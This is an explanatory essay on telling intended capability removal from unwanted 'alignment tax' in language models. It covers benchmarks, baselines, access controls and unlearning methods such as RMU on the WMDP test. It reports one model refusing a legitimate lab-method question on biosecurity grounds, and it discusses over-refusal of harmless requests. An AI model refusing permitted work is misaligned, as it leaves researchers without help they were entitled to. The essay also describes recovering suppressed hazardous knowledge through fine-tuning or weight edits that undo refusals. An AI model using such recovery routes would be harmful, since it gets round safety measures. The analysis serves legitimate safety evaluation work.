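# Telling intended capability removal from unwanted alignment tax

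## Three kinds of capability loss that look alike in test scores

Alignment work on a language model is any training or adjustment meant to make the model do what its developers and users intend without causing harm. It often lowers the model's scores on standard tests. Some of that loss may be intended and some may be unwanted damage, and a single score rarely shows which.

In three simplified cases, a developer changes a model and its scores fall. The first developer erases detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model, which then fails questions on virology. The second trains its model to stop flattering people, and users rate its answers lower because people tend to like flattery. The third trains its model to refuse harmful requests and finds afterwards that the model makes more mistakes in mathematics.

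All three developers see a lower score. The virology loss is a success even though it lowers the total. Losing the flattery is also a success, but that model has not lost an ability, because it can still write flattery when asked and has only stopped doing so unasked. The mistakes in mathematics are damage. People in the field call what a model loses by being aligned its "alignment tax", a phrase loose enough to cover all three cases.

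### How training produces abilities and habits

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the function predicts the next piece of text well across a corpus made up of all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web. Nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. But a model that continues text well does not necessarily answer requests well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

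Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. The kind that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights so that the reward model would score its answers higher.

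This last training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. With under 2% of the compute used in pretraining, RLHF is unlikely to teach a model much that is new. Much of its effect is to change which existing abilities the model uses, and when.

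A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to do its best at a task, while a disposition is what it tends to do in ordinary use. GPT-3 had some capability to follow instructions in French, which Ouyang and colleagues could bring out with careful prompting, but it had little disposition to do so. In their tests of toxic language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted for respectful text, but its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when explicitly prompted for toxic text. InstructGPT had kept the ability to write abuse and had become better at producing what it was prompted for.

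### What an average hides

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare different models, or one model before and after a change. One of the best known is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, professional law, US foreign policy and virology. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% overall, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. Today's best models score far higher, but researchers still commonly use MMLU to check whether alignment training has harmed other capabilities.

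The overall score is a weak check on which capabilities a model has lost. Suppose a model gets 70% in each of 57 equally weighted subjects, and an intervention cuts virology to 40%. The mean falls by 30/57, or about 0.53 points. Even if the model lost virology entirely and scored 25% by guessing, the mean would fall by only 45/57, or 0.79 points. Suppose a different intervention leaves virology alone but takes six points off each of five subjects: abstract algebra, high school statistics, and elementary, high school and college mathematics. These losses also total 30 points, so the mean falls by the same 0.53 points. A change in how much the model flatters users would hardly affect the score, because a multiple-choice question about thermodynamics gives the model no user to flatter.

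The original scoring makes a narrow loss even harder to see. Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy over all 14,079 test questions, so larger subjects count for more. The smallest subjects have 100 questions. A 30-point fall in one of them adds 30 wrong answers and lowers the total score by 0.21 points. If the questions are treated as independent draws, a 70% score on the whole test has a standard error of about 0.39 points, so a reader could easily take the change for noise. On that subject's 100 questions, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a 30-point fall is unmistakable.

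Real models show a similar pattern. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares a weaker and a stronger setting of the same alignment method on two small open models, using four tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, weaker | Qwen2.5-7B, stronger | Llama 3.1-8B, weaker | Llama 3.1-8B, stronger |
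|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.4 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| CMMLU | 81.8 | 80.5 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.2 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 61.1 | 54.3 | 61.1 |

With stronger alignment, the Qwen model's score fell by two points on MMLU and by nearly 17 in mathematics, so looking only at MMLU would miss the larger loss. The Llama model's mean score across the four tests rose from 54.7 to 56.0, even though its mathematics score fell by more than two points. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* describes the pattern as a slight decrease in reasoning, which understates the Qwen result.

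Separate scores for each skill are therefore much better than an average, but they still measure performance under only one set of conditions. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU when the prompt contained only the questions and 43.9% when it also included a few solved examples. The model's weights were identical both times. A drop of six points after fine-tuning could mean that the model has lost knowledge or that it now needs more help from the prompt to use it. The loss on GSM8K is unwanted either way, because nobody intended to remove arithmetic from Qwen, but we can't tell from the table whether the model reasons worse or has picked up a habit that lowers its score.

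### Where the phrase "alignment tax" comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the benchmarks that people now use to measure it. The EA Forum's entry on *alignment tax* includes among its readings a 2017 page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano saw a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

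Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post that accompanies the talk, divides the research field in a diagram that puts making AI aligned and making AI competent on separate branches. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the tax applies only to alignment. Society could pay the tax, for instance through agreements among developers, or researchers could find ways to lower it. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning a system makes it useless. Between these extremes, alignment may take extra developer time or computation, or reduce performance.

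Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the last of these in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their main alignment method was to put a long prompt before each task, made up of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They gave models of many sizes two Python programming tests, with and without the prompt. Small models wrote noticeably worse code with it, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

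A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so removing it restores the old score. The alignment tax on the small models was real for anyone using them with the prompt, but the models had lost no capability in the sense defined above. Askell and colleagues attributed the tax to the prompt confusing the models. They also found that formatting details changed Lambada scores much more than the prompt did.

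A rise in an alignment score can also partly reflect a gain in capability. For the same work, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 questions to measure how helpful, honest and harmless a model is. They did not try to keep capability from affecting the scores, and larger models did somewhat better even without the alignment prompt.

Most machine learning papers since InstructGPT have used "alignment tax" in the sense that paper gave it. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and worried that it would push people towards models that are "unaligned but more capable on these tasks". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still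 did worse on translation, DROP and a later version of SQuAD.

No one wanted the model to get worse at reading or French. Every loss on the list was harmful, so "tax" was a fair word, and there was no need to ask whether a lower score might be desirable.

### Leike's three taxes and their price in compute

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post circulating by January 2023, Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project, separated three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is what alignment takes in researchers' time, computation and pay for human raters. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT this was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This delay was about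 nine months for GPT-3 and had since fallen to about three.

Leike defines the performance tax one capability at a time. If the unaligned model has performance Z on capability X, and the aligned model has a lower performance Z′, there is a performance tax on X. This is better than an average because it shows which capability got worse, but it applies whether or not anyone wanted to keep X. Taken literally, the model that lost its virology knowledge has a large performance tax on virology. Leike's examples are all unwanted losses. For instance, the safety measures on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 interfered with some legitimate uses.

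He also proposes a price. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at inference time, that is, while answering, to climb from Z′ back to Z, then the tax is T%. Best-of-2 sampling means drawing two answers and keeping the better one. A model that always needs best-of-2 to regain its old score uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. (Leike's other example contains a slip. A model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks uses 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 times the computation, which is a tax of 30%, not the 40% he gives.)

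Expressing the loss in money makes it easier to judge how much is too much. Leike thinks even a 10% extra cost might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because its customers can easily switch. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and have no competitors.

The amount of extra computation needed to regain the old score also hints at what kind of loss has occurred. The Qwen model scored 65.5% in mathematics, down from 82%. If two attempts at a problem failed independently, and a perfect checker picked out any right answer, best-of-2 would score 1 − 0.345², or about 88%. Real attempts tend to fail together on the hard problems, and real checkers make mistakes, so regaining 82% would take more computation than this suggests, but it is probably possible. If a model has really lost its knowledge of virology,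 more samples on open-ended questions only produce more guesses, and no amount of computation will restore the old score. This measure doesn't show whether a loss was intended, because extra computation would also restore the old score if an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge had only half worked.

### Can the tax be negative?

Alignment training sometimes raises scores. The standard evidence is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked whether alignment training compromises capabilities and answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models. They compared models before and after RLHF on seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Small models got worse after RLHF, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when they saw only the question, and about equally well when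 the prompt contained solved examples. RLHF on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of large models that already specialised in code.

Bai and colleagues call this an alignment bonus, but the two conditions suggest a more modest reading. Solved examples help a raw model do its best. If the advantage disappears once the raw model has that help, then much of the bonus is a change of disposition, in which the trained model does without examples what the raw model could already do with them. Bai and colleagues suspect that the gain in programming comes from better instruction following. They also note that they collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favoured the larger models.

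*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a LessWrong post, builds a general argument on results like these. GPT-4 is better aligned and far more useful than its raw base model. The leading companies all adopted RLHF, and the post suggests they did so because they could not compete without it, probably not out of concern about catastrophic risk. If researchers could find more techniques like this, safety would spread without anyone having to give up capability.

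The strongest objection in the comments is that this compares RLHF with the wrong alternative. Anyone who wanted a capable but unaligned product would also run RLHF rather than sell the raw model, and would tell the raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The commenter expects the harmless model to do worse than this helpfulness-only model, if only because it declines some requests. Another commenter similarly argues that spending on alignment still costs a company something if it knows a cheaper way to get the same gain in capability. A third notes that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while a safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

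I think the first reply is right about the baseline, though the cost it predicts may be small.

Bai and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their preference models (reward models) did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness when trained only on helpfulness, and vice versa. The conflict was weaker in larger models. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model, but by only 1.5% in the largest. These figures measure how well models judge answers, not how well they write them, so they are indirect evidence about what an assistant loses when trained to be harmless.

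The post's defenders also argued that counting refusals of harmful requests as lost capability "might be a stretch". Whether that is a stretch depends on the request. A model that declines to help enhance a pathogen and a model that declines to help with chemistry homework have both become less useful to somebody. A developer can count the two refusals differently only after deciding which capabilities to remove, which to protect, and which are contested.

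## How to draw the line between target and protected capabilities

The usual way to measure an alignment tax is to subtract one test score from another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it like this:

tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-tuned model

Both scores come from the same general test suite, and the formula doesn't separate losses the developer intended from losses they didn't. Sun and colleagues' six general tests include MMLU, so if a developer erased a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, every virology question it now failed would add to the tax. This is a problem when someone uses the formula to judge an attempt at removal, but not in their own experiments, because they train models to behave safely and aren't trying to remove knowledge.

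*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This has the same gap, and it also makes a loss part of the definition, although Bai and colleagues found that some scores rise. The subtraction at least allows for such gains, as a negative tax.

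### Three accounts instead of one

A developer can fix the formula by sorting the test questions into three groups and scoring each group separately. Target questions test capabilities the developer intends to remove, protected questions test capabilities it intends to keep, and contested questions test capabilities that reasonable people disagree about.

Suppose a test has 50 target, 150 contested and 800 protected questions, and a model initially answers 70% of each group correctly. Two developers then change the model using different methods, A and B.

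| Questions | Before | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (50) | 35 (70%) | 12 (24%) | 35 (70%) |
| Contested (150) | 105 (70%) | 60 (40%) | 105 (70%) |
| Protected (800) | 560 (70%) | 556 (69.5%) | 488 (61%) |
| All (1,000) | 700 (70%) | 628 (62.8%) | 628 (62.8%) |

The usual formula gives both methods a tax of 7.2 points. But method A cut the target score to about chance level for four-choice questions and barely affected the protected capabilities. Method B left the target capability intact, so all 72 of the answers it lost are unwanted damage to protected capabilities.

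The size of A's tax depends on whether the contested questions count as protected. If the developer leaves them out, the tax is 0.5 points. If they count, the score falls from 665 to 616 out of 950, a tax of 5.2 points. B's tax is 9 points without them and 7.6 with them, so A is the better method either way, but A's tax varies tenfold. The developer can at least report both figures, but more testing can't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what the model should be able to do.

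The developer has to sort the questions into target and protected groups before the intervention. Otherwise, they could see which scores fell, move those questions into the target group and call the loss a success. Small groups also give imprecise scores. With 50 questions, a score of 24% has a standard error of about 6 points, so A's true target score could easily be 30%. On the 800 protected questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a half-point loss may be due to chance.

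*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, recommends reporting capability, safe behaviour and companies' disclosures separately rather than merging them into a single safety score. That helps, but a single capability score would still combine results on virology and algebra.

Many contested capabilities are dual-use. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) lists pairs of tasks that draw on the same skills, such as modelling vaccine candidates and making a virus more transmissible, or checking that a software patch works and finding ways to exploit the flaw. A question about a shared skill belongs to both the target and the protected group.

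A developer also cannot find the boundary in the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the example of making a model forget how to help with bombs. They argue that whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them is a policy choice. Some capabilities have no identifiable source in the data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes capabilities that arise when a model combines harmless skills, such as understanding language and reasoning. Target knowledge may also have a protected use. The same paper warns that removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms, presumably because a model that knows nothing about pathogens is worse at recognising a dangerous request.

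### When a model has a capability

The three accounts count right answers, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean a missing capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a long-standing analysis of human ability, on which people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability in bad lighting, even if he makes mistakes. But a perfect score wouldn't show that he had it if he had memorised the labels of the vases he was tested on.

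On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "tries" without assuming that models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that the model was doing that task. One way to test this is to vary the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will fail this test, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

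Harding and Sharadin's procedure for testing a capability discards outputs that aren't attempts, including refusals. Suppose method C makes the model refuse all 50 target questions. The model scores zero, lower than A's 12, but discarding the refusals leaves nothing to measure, so the zero is no evidence that the capability has gone. Harding and Sharadin think RLHF mostly works this way, leaving the model able to succeed at harmful tasks if it tries but making it try less often.

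It makes sense to score target questions by the best the model can do and protected questions by what users receive, with refusals counted as failures. Scoring protected questions by the model's best performance would be too generous, because a model may be able to answer a harmless chemistry question but refuse, leaving the student who asked without an answer. A developer should also record which protected failures are refusals, because refusals may be much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

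This account also explains why it is harder to show that a capability is absent than that it is present. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show presence, but absence means failure under every set of conditions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and tries to improve its average performance, while alignment research must show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case.

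Suppose RLHF worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin say that most people would call the ability gone, yet the account might still count it as present, because the model might succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible amendment, which also requires that something the model is reasonably likely to do would lead to success. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review that finds no agreed concept of capability in the field, mentions a stricter idea, that a model can add if it contains any circuit that can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. On this view, no amount of prompting could prove a capability absent. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the more practical question is whether someone could bring the capability back and how much that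 would cost.

### A two-part criterion for success

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, state a criterion that deals with this concern. An attempt at removal succeeds only if both of these conditions hold:

- loss on protected capabilities ≤ ε
- highest target score, over every question format and every recovery attempt within budget B ≤ τ

Here ε is the most damage the developer will accept and τ is the highest acceptable target score. The formats might include open questions, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions, because a model that cannot produce an answer may still recognise it. Recovery attempts include fine-tuning the model and editing its weights to stop it refusing. The budget B limits the attacker's resources. Proud and Fram also require testing the model at the released version's numerical precision, since rounding the weights can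 erase small changes.

In an experiment on removing the programming language Perl, the researchers allowed the share of solved problems to fall by less than 10 percentage points in each of two other languages, Python and Bash. They also limited the loss on general text to 0.05 nats, so the model could give the actual next piece of text up to about 5% less probability on average. The ten-point allowance is generous, since Method B lost nine points on protected questions and would still pass.

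B still fails on the target. If the developer sets ε at one point and τ at 30%, Method A seems to pass, because it lost only half a point on protected questions and scores 24% on the target. But the developer has tried only one format and no attacks. If yes-or-no questions or an hour of fine-tuning raised the target score to 60%, A would fail. It would also fail if the contested questions counted as protected, because its score on them fell by 30 points. Proud and Fram do want an edit to leave dual-use skills intact.

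The criterion also gives a way to define suppression and removal, by comparing the smallest budget that raises the target score back above τ with the budget needed to teach the capability to a similar model that never had it. If recovery takes a small fraction of the budget for learning anew, the method has only suppressed the capability. If the two budgets are about equal, the method has removed it. For example, if learning anew takes 1,000 hours on a certain machine, a capability that returns after five hours was suppressed, and one that returns after 900 was removed. One that returns after 300 is in between, and reporting the ratio is more informative than choosing either label.

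A model can score low under ordinary questioning whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), Jang and Lee found that most of the 12 unlearning methods they tried on image classifiers suppressed information rather than removed it. Even removal doesn't make recovery impossible. Proud and Fram point out that no change to the weights could do so, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch.

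A capability that has been removed can still be easy to regain if it is easy to learn. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It reported that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". If the filter caught everything relevant, these models had no hidden capability to restore, and quick recovery would mean that the skill was easy to learn. The ratio distinguishes removal from suppression, but how much protection removal gives depends on the absolute effort needed to regain the capability.

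Suppression is sometimes all a developer needs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, classifies methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression and calls suppression the more pragmatic choice. If a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders can't edit the weights, so the company may only need to test against attacks made through prompts and any fine-tuning service it offers. Harding and Sharadin say that a perfect output filter would "mask" an ability. The model would still have the ability, but the model and filter together would not. Anyone can run the model without the filter once the weights are public.

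### Choosing the baseline

An alignment tax is a loss compared with a baseline model, and the choice of baseline changes which loss is measured and how large it is. Sun and colleagues' formula uses the pretrained model as the baseline, but their experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which were already tuned to follow instructions.

After method A, the model gets 556 protected questions right, or 69.5%. To see how much the choice of baseline can matter, suppose the possible baselines have the following scores, which are invented but plausible.

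| Baseline | Protected score | Method A's tax, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 520 (65%) | −4.5 |
| Model just before method A | 560 (70%) | 0.5 |
| Model tuned only to be helpful | 584 (73%) | 3.5 |
| Model retrained without the target data | 552 (69%) | −0.5 |

Using the pretrained model as the baseline understates the alignment tax, because it counts gains from ordinary instruction tuning as gains from safety work. Including solved examples in the prompt reduces this problem, as it did in Bai and colleagues' comparison.

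The model just before the intervention is the right baseline for measuring the effect of that one step, but this comparison misses any tax that earlier safety training has already imposed. A model tuned only to be helpful avoids this problem and is probably the best baseline for the alignment tax as a whole. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* preferred this comparison. However, this baseline requires a second tuning run with different instructions and data, and small differences between the two runs can look like a tax.

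The retrained model comes from a different tradition. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples, the forget set. In their sense, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on everything else. Because training involves chance, the exact definition compares the range of models each procedure could produce.

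This standard can require a loss that would count as damage under every other baseline. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and must now make the model unlearn them. If the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, it has to lose that improvement too, and a method that preserved the improvement wouldn't count as unlearning, though it might be useful.

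The standard can also require too little for safety. A retrained model can still answer questions about facts in the forget set if those facts also appear elsewhere in the training data. Suppose the retrained model in the example gets 20 of the 50 target questions right. Its score of 40% is over the safety team's limit of 30%, even though the developer has deleted exactly the specified data. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence and say that a developer who still wants the model not to answer has a different goal, which should have a different name.

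Even so, the retrained model is useful for safety work because it helps explain a contested loss. Suppose it gets 75 contested questions right. The original model got 105 and the model treated with method A got 60, a loss of 45. The retrained model never saw the target data and gets 30 fewer right than the original, so 30 of the 45 come from the choice of data to exclude. The other 15 are extra damage from method A, which a better method might avoid. The developer could reduce the loss of 30 only by excluding less data or by adding harmless material that teaches the same skills.

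Retraining a large model for this purpose is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before the forget set entered training, as long as researchers say what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. The specialised protein models that AISI studied are small enough to make actual retraining more practical.

### Who decides and who pays

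A vaccine researcher using the model after method A finds that it gets 40% of the contested questions right, down from 70%. The safety team may have meant to remove exactly those skills, but a reported tax of 0.5 points misstates the loss for this researcher.

Biologists already face a milder version of this problem. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test, run with the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, in which several models were given a question about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models answered, and Quick graded two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. With one question and one grader, the test is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. The refusal also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 lacks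 the knowledge, but the researchers had to get their answer elsewhere.

Anthropic acknowledges this kind of loss in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company says it passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It planned to give trusted biologists access. Anthropic also offers a later model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Restricting access this way means a contested capability can stay in the model while the company decides who may use it.

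Wybitul (2025) makes the general case for such checks in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is harmless from a vaccine researcher, but it could also be one of several innocent-looking questions whose answers together show someone how to help a virus evade the immune system. A company can't tell which from the wording, and anyone can invent a reassuring story in a chat. He proposes that companies sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require proof of identity for some and a biosafety certificate for others. These checks can only help legitimate users if the company would otherwise refuse everyone, but they create extra work for those users if it would otherwise answer everyone.

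Wybitul argues that even a crude system would cause little disruption, since checking every question related to pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. Like an average test score, that figure can hide a large effect on a small group. Most users would never notice the system, but a virologist might encounter it in almost every conversation. A company that wants to know how much the system disrupts virologists' work has to measure its effect on them separately.

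The checks can also harm legitimate users. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers there. He also warns that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance. Access controls can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without a credential check. Its developer therefore has to give vaccine researchers and attackers the same capabilities.

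The company that makes a model now often decides where to draw the line. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Wybitul proposes that outside experts help set the categories, building on existing rules such as biosafety levels and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists both controlled chemicals and their ingredients. The experts would have to consider people who never use the model, because these people would be among the victims of an attack and none of the three accounts includes them. The decision to remove a contested capability therefore can't rest on users' losses alone, but the people deciding should know how large those losses are and who bears them.

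## Removing hazardous knowledge and what is lost with it

To remove hazardous knowledge from a model, researchers have to specify what to remove and what to keep using two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the hazardous knowledge, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. An unlearning method changes the model until it does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. Knowledge in neither set has no explicit protection, and much of the damage is to this knowledge.

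### Testing for dangerous knowledge without teaching it

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

Publishing questions on how to build a weapon would help people build one, so the team wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as its precursors and components. Some questions cover published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, since anyone designing a new virus would need to understand much of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls.

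Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, basic facts about cells should stay, a recipe for smallpox should go, and expert-level virology lies in between. Their test questions and unlearning method both target the middle level, in the hope that the most dangerous knowledge will go with it. There is some evidence that this works, since the method also removed knowledge that they tested with a private set of more sensitive questions. But vaccine researchers need expert virology, so even a method that does exactly what Li and colleagues want will remove contested capabilities along with the target.

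### Scrambling what the model computes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses as input. Li and colleagues' method changes the model so that text about a hazardous topic produces activations that later layers can't use.

The first version of the paper calls the method CUT. A later version revises it and renames it RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU works like this:

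1. Choose a layer, and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random direction u, a list of numbers as long as the activations, and keep it fixed. Multiply it by a large number c to get a target, c·u.
3. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far its activations are from the target.
4. Run harmless text through both the model and the frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
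5. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat.

In training, a "loss" is a number that the procedure tries to make small. If h(t) stands for the changed model's activations at token t, and h₀(t) for the frozen copy's, the losses are:

- forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
- retain loss = average over harmless text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²
- total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

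The double bars with the small 2 mean the squared distance, and α sets how much protecting the harmless text matters.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, c is 50 and u is (0.6, 0.8), so the target is (30, 40). If a hazardous token starts at (1, 2), its forget loss is 29² + 38², or 2,285. The retain loss starts at zero because the model and its copy are still identical, so the first adjustment only pushes hazardous text towards the target. If that push also moves a harmless token from (3, 1) to (4, 1), the retain loss rises to 1. With α at 1,200, this adds 1,200 to the total loss, and the next adjustment will tend to undo the shift.

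The retain loss can only correct shifts that show up in the retain set. If the retain set contains no introductory virology, the procedure can damage the model's knowledge of that subject without raising the retain loss.

CUT pushed activations along a direction that Li and colleagues derived from keywords for the hazardous topic, such as "malware analysis". RMU used a random direction instead and worked about as well. Li and colleagues suggest that both methods work by making the activations on hazardous text unusually large. RMU takes little compute because it changes the weights in only three layers, but they concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Further training on cybersecurity text restored the score of a model treated with CUT.

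### What Zephyr lost

Li and colleagues tested CUT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and compared it with LLMU, an earlier method that trains on the model's outputs rather than its activations. These are the percentage scores from the first version of the paper. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Original | After CUT | After LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 59.5 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 38.2 |
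| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 54.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 40.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

CUT lowered the score on biology, the target of removal, by 36 points and the MMLU score by 1.5. LLMU lowered the biology score by only 6 points and the MMLU score by 13. It also ruined the model as an assistant, lowering its score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00. The comparison may be a little unfair to LLMU, because Li and colleagues had to adapt it to a kind of text it wasn't designed for, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap this large.

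CUT does more damage to subjects close to the target. It left Zephyr with no measurable knowledge of virology and lowered its computer security score by 13 points, the same drop that LLMU caused. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, these two losses would lower the overall score by 0.75 points, half of Zephyr's total loss. CUT spares distant subjects such as history much better than LLMU does, but on close subjects its only advantage is that it also removed the target knowledge.

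The larger model, Yi-34B, lost more computing knowledge. Its computer security score fell from 84% to 46% and its college computer science score from 67% to 52%, while its overall MMLU score fell by only 3.9 points.

To support later research on unlearning, Li and colleagues also tried removing ordinary school subjects, such as economics, from Zephyr. These subjects are not considered dangerous, so the experiments show how damage spreads without requiring a judgment about which knowledge is hazardous.

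| Subject removed | Its score | Related subject to keep | Its score | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

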